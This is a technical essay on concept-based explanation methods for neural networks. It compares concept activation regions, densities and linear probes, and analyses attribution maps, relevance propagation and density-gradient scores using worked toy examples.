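The sign of the density can mislead in layers that end in a ReLU, as many do, because their activations are never negative. Suppose the positive examples average (3, 1) and the negative ones average (1, 1). The density is then 2h₁, which is 2 even at the average negative example and cannot be below zero for any representation in that layer. The support vector classifier can correct this with its constant term β, which the density lacks.

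Crabbé and van der Schaar nevertheless chose a linear kernel for their main medical example. They trained a network to predict whether men with prostate cancer would die of it, and tested whether its last hidden layer encoded the five grades that doctors assign to such tumours. The classifiers recognised the grades of new patients with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. But with a linear kernel, the region is one side of a flat boundary, so the result does not depend on anything CARs add to linear probes. The network's inputs also included the two Gleason scores that doctors use to calculate the grade by a simple rule.

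### Regions compared with linear probes

The main test of the smoothness assumption is whether regions recognise concepts in new inputs better than linear probes do. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained three networks. The first identifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and its concepts are loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. The second labels heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECG) as normal or abnormal, and its concepts are four kinds of abnormality defined by cardiologists. The third is Inception-v3, an image network adapted to distinguish 200 bird species in the CUB dataset, and its concepts are 112 visual attributes such as wing colour.

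At several layers of each network, they fitted a support vector classifier with a Gaussian kernel and a linear classifier to the same 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. They measured accuracy on 50 positive and 50 negative held-out examples. For digits and heartbeats, they repeated this ten times with new samples.

The regions were substantially more accurate than linear probes, especially in the later layers. On the last hidden layer of Inception-v3, their accuracy averaged 93 per cent over the bird attributes. On the same layer of ResNet-50, the advantage was much smaller, with accuracies of 89 per cent for regions and 87 per cent for linear probes, each plus or minus one point.

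The result for regions seems robust to the settings. Searching for a better kernel, width and error penalty for the bird attributes did not improve on the 93 per cent. On the digits, accuracy stopped rising at about 200 examples per set, and the Gaussian kernel did best on new images. The Matérn kernel separated the training examples perfectly but did worse on new ones. Because a flexible kernel can fit almost any set of examples, only accuracy on held-out examples shows how good it is.

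Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the advantage in late layers with Cover's theorem, which says roughly that flat boundaries separate points more easily in spaces with more dimensions. The digit network fits this explanation because its last hidden layer has only five activations for ten digits. There are 1,024 ways to divide ten digits into two groups. If each digit formed a tight cluster, a flat boundary in five dimensions could produce only 764 of them. With the ten activations of the previous layer, it could produce them all.

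The explanation fits the birds less well. The last layer of Inception-v3 has 2,048 activations, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 400 examples, however they are labelled. The linear probes there must have found boundaries that generalised poorly, or failed to find good ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar also trained the probes differently from the regions, using stochastic gradient descent, a method of many small corrections, with a fixed learning rate. Running the support vector classifier with a linear kernel on the birds would show how much of the gap comes from the kernel.

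The choice of concepts may also favour regions. Crabbé and van der Schaar selected concepts that match the classes unambiguously. In their digit data, every 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9 counts as having a loop and no other digit does. By the last hidden layer, a well-trained network has gathered each digit into its own cluster. A flexible classifier can then detect "loop" by learning which five clusters carry the label, even if the looped digits have nothing in common in that layer. It would probably do as well on an arbitrary concept such as "is a 1, 4 or 8". One could test this by leaving every 9 out of the examples and checking whether the 9s still fall in the loop region.

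A permutation test, which refits the classifier after shuffling the concept labels, gave p-values below 0.05 for every concept except some bird attributes at two earlier Inception layers. The test used only 25 shuffles per concept for the birds, so the smallest possible p-value by the usual formula is 1/26, or 0.038. An attribute therefore passes only if the classifier does better with the true labels than with every one of the 25 shuffled sets. About four of the 112 attributes would pass by chance alone.

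Crabbé and van der Schaar also suggest that concept regions become more accurate in deeper layers, though this may not hold for every concept. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) reports that layers near the input typically encode colours and textures better.

In a small test on text, they trained a network to classify film reviews and looked for the concept "positive adjective" in its last hidden layer. The concept region classified 87 per cent of 60 new sentences correctly. The negative examples all came from a collection of poems, so unless the positive examples were also verse, part of this accuracy may come from telling poetry from prose.

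### How concept examples lie in hidden layers

Clusters as tidy as those of the four animals may be rare in practice. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) argue that single vectors and separable regions are both too simple to describe how a network represents concepts. A network may split a human concept into several sub-concepts, and its representations of different concepts may overlap.

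To study this, they computed a separate vector for each image. For a photograph of a car, they learned one weight per channel of the chosen layer, so that the weighted sum of the channels reproduced the car's outline against its background. They then looked for clusters among these vectors, using six networks and three sets of photographs. The vectors for cars formed separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In DETR, a network that locates objects in images, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped, and some clusters mixed bicycles with motorcycles or capybaras with bears.

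The sub-concepts are a reason to represent a concept as a region with several parts instead of a single direction. They don't rule out linear probes by themselves, because near and distant cars can form two clusters and still lie on the same side of a flat boundary. Mikriukov and colleagues also report that a vector trained on as few as 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller sub-concepts. A density retains them, but weights each by its share of the positive examples.

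The overlap is a bigger problem for the region than for the density. Where trucks and cars mix, the density falls towards zero, but the classifier still outputs yes or no. The smoothness assumption does tolerate some mixing, since it requires only that the concept be mostly present on one side, contrary to the description of CARs as strictly separable.

These vectors are weights that separate an object from its surroundings, not the representations h that a density compares. Two cars may therefore have different vectors if only one is in front of a forest. Mikriukov and colleagues also suspect that labelling errors cause much of the overlap, since annotators sometimes marked the same vehicle as both a car and a truck.

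In *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024) report a less favourable result for regions. They trained networks only to tell cats from dogs and examined whether the hidden layers also grouped the animals by breed. For each of 50 photographs, they used its nearest neighbours in the layer as the positive examples of a concept, then measured what share of the resulting group had the same breed as the photograph. For regions, the share was between 2 and 4 per cent. With 37 breeds in the dataset, a random group would reach about 3 per cent. For CAVs, the group consisted of the images whose representations pointed most nearly in the vector's direction, and the share was between 21 and 39 per cent.

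Chang and colleagues call the region "excessively broad". The comparison is somewhat uneven, because they ranked the images for the CAV and kept the best matches, but for the region they only checked whether each image fell inside it. Ranking the images by concept density would have been closer to the CAV procedure. Their neighbour sets were also small, typically 5 to 10 images, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend about 200 examples. The result still shows that a region fitted to a few similar examples can include far more than what those examples have in common.

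Their comparison of distances is also relevant to the density, because a Gaussian kernel uses straight-line distance. Among a photograph's nearest neighbours by that measure, 17 to 28 per cent shared its breed, far more than chance. The share was 30 to 33 per cent when they instead measured distance by counting the neurons in later layers that switched on for one photograph and off for the other. Unlike the Gaussian kernel, this count reflects what the rest of the network does with the representation.

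## Maps of the input features behind each score

A high concept density for stripes shows that a photograph lies among striped examples in the hidden layer, but not which part of the photograph is responsible. In a photograph of a zebra, one would expect it to be the animal's body and not the grass. To check this, Crabbé and van der Schaar divide the density among the pixels, producing a separate map for each concept.

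### Attributing the density instead of the class output

Attribution methods require a function that maps an input to a single number. An ordinary heat map uses the class output l_k(g(x)), while a density map uses ρ(g(x)), with ρ built from the examples. The method then returns one value per pixel, or one per time step for a heartbeat. Any attribution method works, and Crabbé and van der Schaar use Integrated Gradients in their experiments.

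The density-based explanation therefore computes gradients too. If J is the matrix of slopes of the activations with respect to the pixels, the pixel gradients of the two functions are

$$J^{\top}\nabla\rho(h) \quad\text{and}\quad J^{\top}\nabla l_k(h).$$

A density map differs from an ordinary map in the function it explains. Both functions use the same feature extractor, but only the one behind the ordinary map depends on the head. One could also make a density map without derivatives, by covering parts of the photograph and recording how the density changes.

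If the attribution method is complete, its values a_i satisfy

$$\sum_i a_i = \rho(g(x)) - b,$$

where b depends on the method. For Integrated Gradients, it is the density of the baseline input. A positive value means that the pixel helped to move the representation towards the concept, and a negative value means that it moved the representation away. The proof takes one line, because completeness holds for any function that returns a single number. The score of a linear probe has the same property, so completeness is no advantage of regions over CAVs.

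The horse network, which encodes a blue background but does not use it, shows how far the two maps can diverge. Suppose the photograph has two parts, the animal and the background, which set h₁ and h₂ directly. The baseline is (0, 0), the photograph of a horse against a blue sky is (1, 1), and the examples for "blue background" lie at the four corners of the unit square. With a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, Integrated Gradients gives:

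| Function explained | Animal | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "horse" | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Density of "blue background" | −0.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Both maps are correct for the function they explain, but only the first explains the answer "horse".

### Baselines

The density of that photograph is 0.43, half the sum in the table. The other half comes from the baseline, which coincides with a negative example and has a density of −0.43. A density map therefore explains the difference in density between the input and the baseline, and it depends on the choice of baseline as much as an ordinary map does.

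For handwritten digits, Crabbé and van der Schaar use a black image as the baseline, because the white strokes carry the information. For heartbeats, they use a series of zeros. Bird photographs have backgrounds of many colours, so no single colour can represent missing information. For these, they use a copy of the photograph heavily blurred with a Gaussian filter of width 50.

An input with no digit or bird may still not be neutral for a concept. A black image's representation could lie near those of thin digits such as 1, which are positive examples of "vertical line". The map would then explain only the density that the strokes add to an already positive value. Blurring removes the stripes from a striped back, but it may leave much of the darkness of a black breast, so the map could understate how much the breast's colour contributes to the score.

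In the prostate cancer example, the baseline is a vector of zeros. Crabbé and van der Schaar standardised the continuous inputs, so zero means an average value. They coded each category as a separate 0-or-1 input, so the baseline patient belongs to no category.

This example is still a useful check on the maps, because the grade depends only on the two Gleason scores. The network also receives the patient's age, a blood test result and the clinical stage, but overall, the Gleason scores had the largest attributions for the grades, as they should.

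The bird maps were less precise, and some maps for breast colour highlighted pixels outside the breast. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest training the concept classifiers on images in which the relevant body part is marked. Without such marks, the classifier can use any other feature that black-breasted birds share.

### How the maps correlate

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether the maps are specific to their concepts. Their two requirements were that a density map should differ from the ordinary map of the class output, and that the maps of two concepts should resemble each other only if similar features identify both. Using the last hidden layer, they computed Integrated Gradients for each concept density and for the probability of the true class. They used the whole test set for digits and heartbeats, but memory limits restricted them to six concepts and 600 photographs for birds.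 They calculated the Pearson correlation between the attribution values of each pair of maps.

The density maps correlated only weakly with the ordinary maps, and the absolute correlation was below 0.25 on all three datasets. Most pairs of concepts were also weakly correlated. The exceptions included loop and curvature in digits (0.71) and striped and solid backs in birds (0.86 in absolute value). Crabbé and van der Schaar print the second correlation without a minus sign but describe it as negative, which makes sense because a back cannot be both striped and solid.

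They take the exceptions as evidence that the maps capture real associations between concepts. But the overlap between the example sets alone could produce much of the correlation. In their digit data, loop and curvature have the same label for every digit except 3 and 5, which count as curved but have no loop.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each digit forms its own tight cluster, far from the others, so that an image's density depends only on its closeness to examples of its own digit. The loop density multiplies this closeness by 1/5 for the five digits with a loop and by −1/5 for the other five. The curvature density multiplies it by 1/7 for the seven curved digits and by −1/3 for 1, 4 and 7. The two maps of any image are then the same map multiplied by different numbers. With equally many images of each digit, equally strong maps and an average attribution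 of about zero, the correlation is 0.65. This is close to the reported 0.71, even though the layer in this calculation encodes only which digit an image shows, not its loops or curves.

The vertical line and curvature concepts use the same data with opposite labels. Swapping the positive and negative examples reverses the sign of the density and of every attribution, so the two maps should be nearly perfect opposites no matter which pixels affect the representation. A better test would compare concepts with different shapes but similar labels, or include arbitrary groups of digits as a control.

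Crabbé and van der Schaar take the weak correlation with the ordinary maps to mean that the concept maps are specific to the concept. If the loop map of an 8 looked just like the ordinary map for "8", it would add no information. The weak correlation could also mean that a density map shows little about what drives the prediction. In the horse network, the two maps differ because the network doesn't use the background.

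A network that ignored loops would probably give a weak correlation, but so might a network that relied on them, so we cannot tell the two apart from the correlation alone. Pixels that close a loop could raise the probability of "8" in one image and lower the probability of "3" in another, while raising the loop density in both. These effects would partly cancel when pooled over all the digits. Separate correlations for each class would avoid some of the cancellation, but even a strong correlation could arise if the same pixels affected the concept and the class independently.

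### Maps from a concept vector

Maps of this kind can be made without a density. In *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) made them from CAVs in two ways.

The gradient-based version keeps the 10% of activations with the largest absolute weights in the CAV. It then computes the gradients of these activations with respect to the pixels for 15 noisy copies of the image, and combines them by averaging their squares or taking their variance. Both operations discard the sign, so the map cannot distinguish pixels that support the concept from pixels that count against it. The other version slides a black patch 30 pixels wide across the image in steps of 10 pixels and records how the linear probe's score changes.

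To measure accuracy, Lucieri and colleagues generated images of large shapes containing smaller ones, such as stars and hexagons, and trained networks to tell two classes apart by the combination of small shapes. This meant they knew where each of the ten concepts was. They kept the top 2 per cent of pixels in each map and measured recall, the share of the concept's true area that these pixels covered. The patch method's average recall was 68 per cent, compared with 38 and 36 per cent for the two gradient variants. For most of the shapes that determined the class, its recall was above 80 per cent.

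All the methods located concepts best in SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex of the three networks. Its linear probes were the least accurate, at 73 per cent compared with 86 per cent for VGG16, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to how well a map will locate the concept.

The maps also showed that some probes had learned something other than the intended concept, which the probes' scores alone would not have revealed. In a network that classified photographs of faces as male or female, the probes for facial hair were over 80 per cent accurate, but the map for "sideburns" highlighted beards in general. Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a general representation of facial hair because telling the styles apart would not have helped with its task. The map for "bald" sometimes highlighted hats.

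These maps explain the probe's score, so, like density maps, they leave out the head.

### Following relevance back from the class output

A different approach starts from the class output and separates the contributions of different concepts on the way back to the pixels. It builds on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which treats the output as a quantity of relevance and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value:

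$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j,$$

where z_ij is the contribution of input i and z_j is the sum of all the contributions. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) adds a filter to this process that lets relevance continue only through selected channels at a chosen layer. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 10, with 6 contributed by a channel that responds to fur and 4 by one that responds to eyes. Blocking the eye channel leaves a relevance of 6 to reach the pixels, and the map shows where the fur in this photograph supported "dog". The map's sum is the concept's share of the class output, whereas the sum of a density map is a change in similarity to examples.

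Here the concepts are the network's own channels, and a person has to work out what each one means. Achtibat and colleagues do this by looking at the images in which a channel had the most relevance for a class. It is more common to look at the images that activate the channel most, but the network may not use the channel in those images. In a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted the bird's head. The filtered maps separated a red spot and black eyes on the head from dots on the body, and the dotted texture was the most relevant concept.

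Four channels in VGG16 all responded to buttons but differed in their relevance to the class output. On a picture of a remote control, they were active in similar places. The two that represented round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control", one that represented keyboard keys had negative relevance, and the fourth had almost none. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. A density for "buttons" might well be high for both pictures, but it would not show that the network used the type of button to tell them apart.

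A channel's relevance is still a share of the output, not a measured effect of removing the channel. When non-linear layers follow a channel, removing it can change the output by more or less than its relevance. Achtibat and colleagues checked the effect in one case, a photograph of a safe with a watermark. They set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another. The channels had contributed to the prediction, but the network could recognise the safe without them.

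They also tested whether people could use the explanations. They trained one network to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. Groups of 25 participants each used one of five explanation methods. With the filtered maps and example images, participants recognised the border's influence in 89 per cent of cases and correctly rejected it in 73 per cent. With Integrated Gradients, the figures were 54 and 50 per cent, close to chance, yet this group was the most confident in its answers. Participants rated the filtered maps the least clear. Only the filtered maps came with example images, so the study does not show how much of the benefit came from the maps.

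### Local targets in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, divide an input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and compute a representation for each one. The inner product of each token's representation with a concept vector gives a simple map of the concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that these values are noisy. In one set of images, only about 40 per cent of the tokens belonging to a concept scored higher than nearly all the tokens from images without it, even at the best layer.

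The highest scores were much more reliable. Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens above a high threshold SuperActivators, and use them instead of the concept vector as the target of the explanation. For a photograph of a person, the target is the average representation of that photograph's SuperActivators for "person". They then use an attribution method to explain the average similarity between the photograph's tokens and this target. The target adapts to the sample, much as the gradient of a concept density does, but it is computed from the sample's own tokens instead of nearby examples.

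They compared the two targets using nine attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measured how well the maps matched the areas that people had marked. For linear probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a model that processes images and text, the results on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, included:

| Method | F1, concept vector | F1, local target |
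|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The average gain over all nine methods was about 0.03. Across the six main datasets, the local target did at least as well in 96 per cent of combinations of method, model and concept vector type. The comparison covered only samples that contained the concept and at least one SuperActivator, so it does not show how the method performs when the concept is present but no token passes the threshold.

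For a linear probe on COCO, a simple map of the tokens' raw similarity to the concept vector reached an F1 of 0.65, higher than any of the nine attribution methods with either target. Goldberg and colleagues report that attribution with local targets beats raw similarity in most of the other combinations.

They also measured faithfulness by adding or removing tokens in order of their attribution. If a map is good, adding its top tokens should raise the explained similarity quickly (insertion), and removing them should lower it quickly (deletion). The local target had higher insertion and lower deletion scores for all nine methods, on both COCO and a collection of student essays. On COCO, its insertion scores were 0.43 to 0.44 and its deletion scores were at most 0.006.

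However, the two targets' scores measure similarity to different things, so they may not be on the same scale. A photograph's tokens may resemble their own average more than they resemble a general concept vector, which would raise the insertion scores regardless of the map's quality. This would not explain the lower deletion scores. Both tests measure changes in similarity to the concept target, not changes in the model's answer, so a map can score well even if the answer does not depend on the concept.

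## Cases in which the two kinds of score disagree

In the square of four animals, tigers at (1, 1) and zebras at (−1, −1) have stripes, while lions at (−1, 1) and cows at (1, −1) do not. One can attach any head to this layer and check a score against the known answer. Take two heads:

$$l_A(h) = h_1, \qquad l_B(h) = h_1h_2.$$

Head A outputs 1 for tigers and cows and −1 for zebras and lions, so its output doesn't help predict whether an animal has stripes. Turning a tiger into a lion lowers the output and turning a zebra into a cow raises it, so removing stripes has no consistent effect. Head B outputs 1 for both striped animals and −1 for both plain ones, so its output is the same as the stripes label. A good explanation should give stripes a role in B's output but no general role in A's.

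The positions and heads are invented, and all their scores below are calculated from the definitions, not taken from a trained network or a paper. The calculations use a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 unless another width is given.

### One density for both heads

A photograph at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the middle of the square and the tigers, has a concept density of 0.227 under either head, because the formula does not include the head. The concept activation region, the TCAR score and the density map do not depend on the head either, so all four would stay the same even if the head output 7 for every photograph.

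Something similar happens when people reuse one pretrained feature extractor for several tasks and train a new head for each. If the extractor stays frozen, a photograph has the same density of "stripes" for every task.

Even the claim that the layer encodes stripes needs some care, because neither activation carries any information about stripes on its own. An animal is striped when h₁ and h₂ have the same sign, so the two have to be combined. Head B multiplies them, but under head A the kernel combines them and nothing in the network does. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of how language models store features, warns that a non-linear probe may succeed where a linear one fails because the probe itself computes the property from simpler features that the model stores as directions. In its extreme example, the "probe" is GPT-3 applied to token embeddings, which could detect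 any property, represented or not. Linear probes can also mislead, since one that adds a "red" direction to a "triangle" direction may seem to have found a feature for red triangles.

The layer still encodes stripes under head A by the usual definition, because one can read them from the representation. This does not show that a part of the network detects stripes.

### When the difference of means vanishes

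A gradient-based score with a single concept direction can't separate A from B in this layout, even though the gradient of the output depends on the head. The difference of means is the zero vector, so its product with any gradient is zero. Stripes therefore score 0 for A, which is reasonable, but also for B, whose output depends only on stripes. Scaling the CAV to length one first, as Kim and colleagues do, would require dividing by zero.

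The general reason, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, is that differences in means can miss properties that show up only in higher moments, such as the spread of the activations or the correlation between them. In the square, the missed property is the correlation, which is 1 among the striped animals and −1 among the plain ones. *ConEx* (2026), a method for making heat maps from concepts, still computes its CAVs from the difference of means. It cites earlier work for the claim that the result is more robust to perturbations than a classifier's normal, but that robustness doesn't help when the two means coincide.

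With real photographs the means would almost never coincide exactly, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the striped examples are balanced but the 100 plain ones are 55 lions and 45 cows. Their mean is (−0.1, 0.1), and the difference of means, scaled to length one, is (0.71, −0.71). Head A then has a sensitivity to stripes of 0.71 on every photograph. Replacing ten of the lions with cows changes this to −0.71. This slight change in the negative examples reverses the vector, an extreme case of the dependence that Schnoor and colleagues warn of. The result for head B is no better. With the first set of examples, its sensitivity is 0 at the centre of both striped clusters, 1.41 for lions and −1.41 for cows.

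A linear probe has the same problem. The best probe separates one corner from the other three, and all four choices of corner work equally well. Head A's sensitivity is 0.71 or −0.71, depending on which corner the probe separates.

Retraining the CAV many times, as Kim and colleagues do, would expose the spurious result for A, because the direction would point each way about equally often and the mean TCAV score would be close to 0.5. But the same would happen for B, so the test would reject stripes for both heads.

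How much this matters depends on how often real layers resemble the square, and some evidence suggests that they often don't. The plain animals are those for which exactly one of h₁ and h₂ is positive, which is the XOR of the two features. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of small networks that compute logical combinations of their inputs, cites an observation by Marks (2024) that directions for the XOR of two features are common in models. Adding such a direction to the square would give it a third activation, h₃ = h₁h₂. The difference of means would then be (0, 0, 2), and the linear score would be correct for both heads, with a sensitivity of 1 for a head that outputs h₃ and 0 for head A. It would still miss a head that did not use h₃ and instead multiplied h₁ and h₂ itself.

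A probe might not find the third activation if it were trained only on tigers and lions, because h₁ and h₃ fit those labels equally well, though they give opposite answers for zebras and cows. In the small network that *Compressed Computation* analyses, reading out the XOR takes much larger weights than reading out a single feature, so a probe with the usual penalty on large weights would probably learn the single feature.

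Another way out is to keep several directions for one concept. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) fits a non-linear predictor of the concept, multiplies its gradient by itself to form a matrix, and averages the matrices over the examples. Squaring stops opposite gradients from cancelling. For the predictor h₁h₂ at the four cluster centres, the average gradient is zero, but the average matrix is

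$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

which correctly indicates that stripes depend on both activations equally. The matrix contains nothing about the head, though, and squaring has removed the sign. For any one photograph, it does not show whether raising h₁ would add stripes or take them away.

### The density-gradient score

A direction that changes from photograph to photograph avoids the cancellation and keeps the sign. In an appendix, Crabbé and van der Schaar put the gradient of the concept density in the place of the CAV in the formula for concept sensitivity. The result is the density-gradient score,

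$$D(x) = \nabla\rho(h)\cdot\nabla l_k(h).$$

This score is positive if a small step in the direction where the density rises fastest also raises the class output. It depends on the head, unlike the density, and it does not need a flat boundary, as a linear sensitivity does.

For the four animals the density splits into a product,

$$\rho(h) = \tfrac12\,a(h_1)\,a(h_2), \qquad a(t) = e^{-(t-1)^2} - e^{-(t+1)^2},$$

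so its slope along h₁ is ½a′(h₁)a(h₂), and likewise for h₂. At (0.5, 0.5), a is 0.673 and a′ is 1.095, which gives a density gradient of (0.369, 0.369), pointing at the tigers. The gradient of head A is (1, 0) and that of head B is (h₂, h₁) = (0.5, 0.5). Both products are 0.369.

So the score does not distinguish the two heads on this photograph either. It is correct, since a small step towards the tigers does raise both outputs. The difference appears at the other corners. The table also includes a head C, which outputs h₁² + h₂², the squared distance from the middle of the square.

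| Representation h | Nearest animal | Density | D for head A | D for head B | D for head C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | tiger | 0.227 | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.737 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | zebra | 0.227 | −0.369 | 0.369 | 0.737 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | lion | −0.227 | 0.369 | 0.369 | −0.737 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | cow | −0.227 | −0.369 | 0.369 | −0.737 |

For head A, the sign follows h₂. A step to the right raises the output in both halves of the square, but in the upper half it leads from the lions towards the tigers and adds stripes, while in the lower half it leads from the zebras towards the cows and removes them. Someone who looked only at the photograph near the tigers would conclude that stripes support A's output, but near the zebras they have the opposite effect.

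Checking only the striped clusters is not enough, as head C shows. Its score is positive near both tigers and zebras, but its output is 2 at all four cluster centres, so stripes make no difference to it. The scores are positive because any step outwards from the middle raises C's output, and near a striped cluster such a step also raises the density. Checking the plain clusters as well reveals the problem, because only head B has a positive score at all four corners.

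A score from one sample cannot show that a head uses stripes. Agreement across striped and plain clusters is much better evidence, but it is still only four small slopes, and any other property that accompanied stripes in all the examples would get the same score. A user would also have to know where the clusters are. The user of a real network has a list of examples rather than a picture of a square, so to check for agreement they would have to compute the score for many samples of different classes, including classes without the concept.

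### Slopes near the peak of a density

A CAV has the same length everywhere, but the gradient of a density falls to zero at the density's peak, where the most typical examples lie. Constant length therefore does not carry over to regions, although Crabbé and van der Schaar write that the density gradient makes all the interpretations of the CAV formalism available for them too.

Moving the photograph from (0.5, 0.5) to the tigers' centre at (1, 1) roughly doubles its density, from 0.227 to 0.482, but reduces head A's density-gradient score about tenfold, from 0.369 to 0.036. Head A's gradient does not change, because the slope of h₁ is 1 everywhere. Head B's score falls from 0.369 to 0.072, even though the head's gradient doubles. The effect resembles saturation, except that the concept function flattens instead of the head.

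The density-gradient score becomes negative beyond the density peak near (1.03, 1.03). At (1.5, 1.5), the score is −0.896, although the density is 0.302, still higher than at (0.5, 0.5), and head B's output has risen to 2.25. A further step outwards would raise the output but move the photograph away from the known tigers, which the score represents as a loss of stripes.

This would affect many ordinary samples. Real tiger samples would scatter around the centre of their cluster, and the density gradient would point towards that centre, so roughly half of them would get a negative score with either head. Counting the positive scores across the class, as TCAV does, would give a share near one half for both heads. The agreement across clusters in the table above depends on choosing four photographs on the inner side of their clusters.

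The severity of the problem depends on the kernel width. With the wider kernel, γ = 0.5, the peak moves out to about (1.54, 1.54), and head A's score falls only from 0.122 to 0.116 between (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). With the narrower kernel, γ = 2, it falls from 0.271 to less than a millionth. Crabbé and van der Schaar's criterion for choosing the width does not prevent the problem, because it rates all three widths the same.

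Rescaling the gradient seems the obvious fix, and it can be done in at least two ways. When scoring a single concept, Bai and colleagues divide by the squared length of its gradient. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which adjusts chemical properties of molecules inside a generative model's hidden layer, divides the gradient of a non-linear probe by its length, so that every local direction has length one. The following table applies both methods to head A's density-gradient score. Its last column replaces the density with a logarithm, explained below.

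| Representation h | Density | D | D ÷ length | D ÷ squared length | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.227 | 0.369 | 0.71 | 1.36 | 1.93 |
| (1, 1) | 0.482 | 0.036 | 0.71 | 13.9 | 2.00 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.302 | −0.299 | −0.71 | −1.67 | 2.00 |
| (4, 4) | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | −5 × 10⁻⁸ | −0.71 | −1.1 × 10⁷ | 2.00 |

After dividing by the squared length, the score rises tenfold from the first photograph to the second instead of falling tenfold, which reverses their ranking. The number 13.9 is the change in output per unit of density for a small step. But the density at (1, 1) can rise by only about 0.001 before it peaks, so a change of one unit is impossible there. At the peak, the density's slope is zero and the score is undefined. Bai and colleagues state the corresponding condition for their simplest case, with one activation and one concept, in which the chain rule requires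 the concept's slope to be non-zero. Their concept function is a fine-tuned network rather than a density, so typical examples need not be at a peak.

Dividing by the length alone works better. Head A scores 0.71 at both of the first two points, as it should with a constant slope, and head B's score rises from 0.71 to 1.41 along with its gradient. *Molecules Meet Language* adds a small constant to the length to avoid division by zero at the peak, but the direction still reverses there, so the score jumps from 0.71 to −0.71 over a very short distance.

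A third repair changes the function. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) compute directions for steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by shifting its activations while it writes. They use the gradient of the logarithm of a ratio between two weighted kernel sums, one emphasising closeness to examples of the desired behaviour and the other closeness to examples of the undesired behaviour. They work on a sphere, but one can try the idea in the square with plain sums over the striped and the plain animals:

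$$r(h) = \log\frac{\sum_n \kappa(h,h_n^+)}{\sum_n \kappa(h,h_n^-)}.$$

Both densities fall as one moves outwards past the tigers, and dividing one by the other cancels the shared decrease. The ratio then reflects how much closer the photograph is to the striped animals than to the plain ones, which keeps rising. Head A's score is 1.93 at (0.5, 0.5) and 2.00 at (1, 1), with no change of sign beyond the peak. At (−0.5, −0.5) the score is −1.93 for A and 1.93 for B, so it still distinguishes the two heads.

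For samples in or near a cluster, this makes the log ratio a better basis for a local explanation than the density, at least in the square. Its weakness is that its score at (4, 4), where there are no examples, is as large as in the middle of the tiger examples (last row).

### A photograph far from every example

The linear score has the same weakness. Showing this requires positive and negative examples with different means, so suppose a person defines stripes with tigers as positives and lions as negatives, leaving out the zebras and cows. The CAV is then (1, 0), and head B's sensitivity equals h₂, which is 1 for a tiger and 4 for a photograph at (4, 4). But the density at (4, 4), recomputed with only tigers and lions, is almost zero (0.000000015).

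The linear answer is correct about the head, since raising h₁ at (4, 4) would raise B's output at exactly that rate. Calling this increase in h₁ "more stripes" is doubtful, because no example near (4, 4) shows what stripes look like there.

For a zebra at (−1, −1), head B's sensitivity to this CAV is −1, which suggests that stripes count against the output, even though that output is the stripes label. The sign is wrong because the probe was trained on tigers and lions, for which stripes lie to the right, whereas for zebras and cows they lie to the left. The zebra's density score is −0.018. Its sign is also wrong, since it puts the zebra slightly on the unstriped side, but the score is more accurate than the sensitivity if a near-zero value is read as "no evidence".

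In other cases the linear score is better. If a layer stores brightness along one axis, a photograph brighter than every example has more of the concept, so its score should not fade to zero. *Molecules Meet Language* makes a similar distinction for chemical properties, recommending local directions when a probe can predict a property but the property does not vary along a stable global axis. However, a person can check for such an axis only where there are examples. A single axis fits the tigers and lions perfectly, and someone looking only at those two clusters could not tell that it fails for zebras.

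Steering experiments give some indirect evidence of what happens when people apply a direction regardless of closeness to the examples used to fit it. Dalili and colleagues fitted several steering methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, then tested the steered models on exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Several methods improved truthfulness but substantially lowered accuracy on the other tasks. The researchers argue that alignment with a direction does not establish closeness to the examples, and they add a separate check, which they call a support gate.

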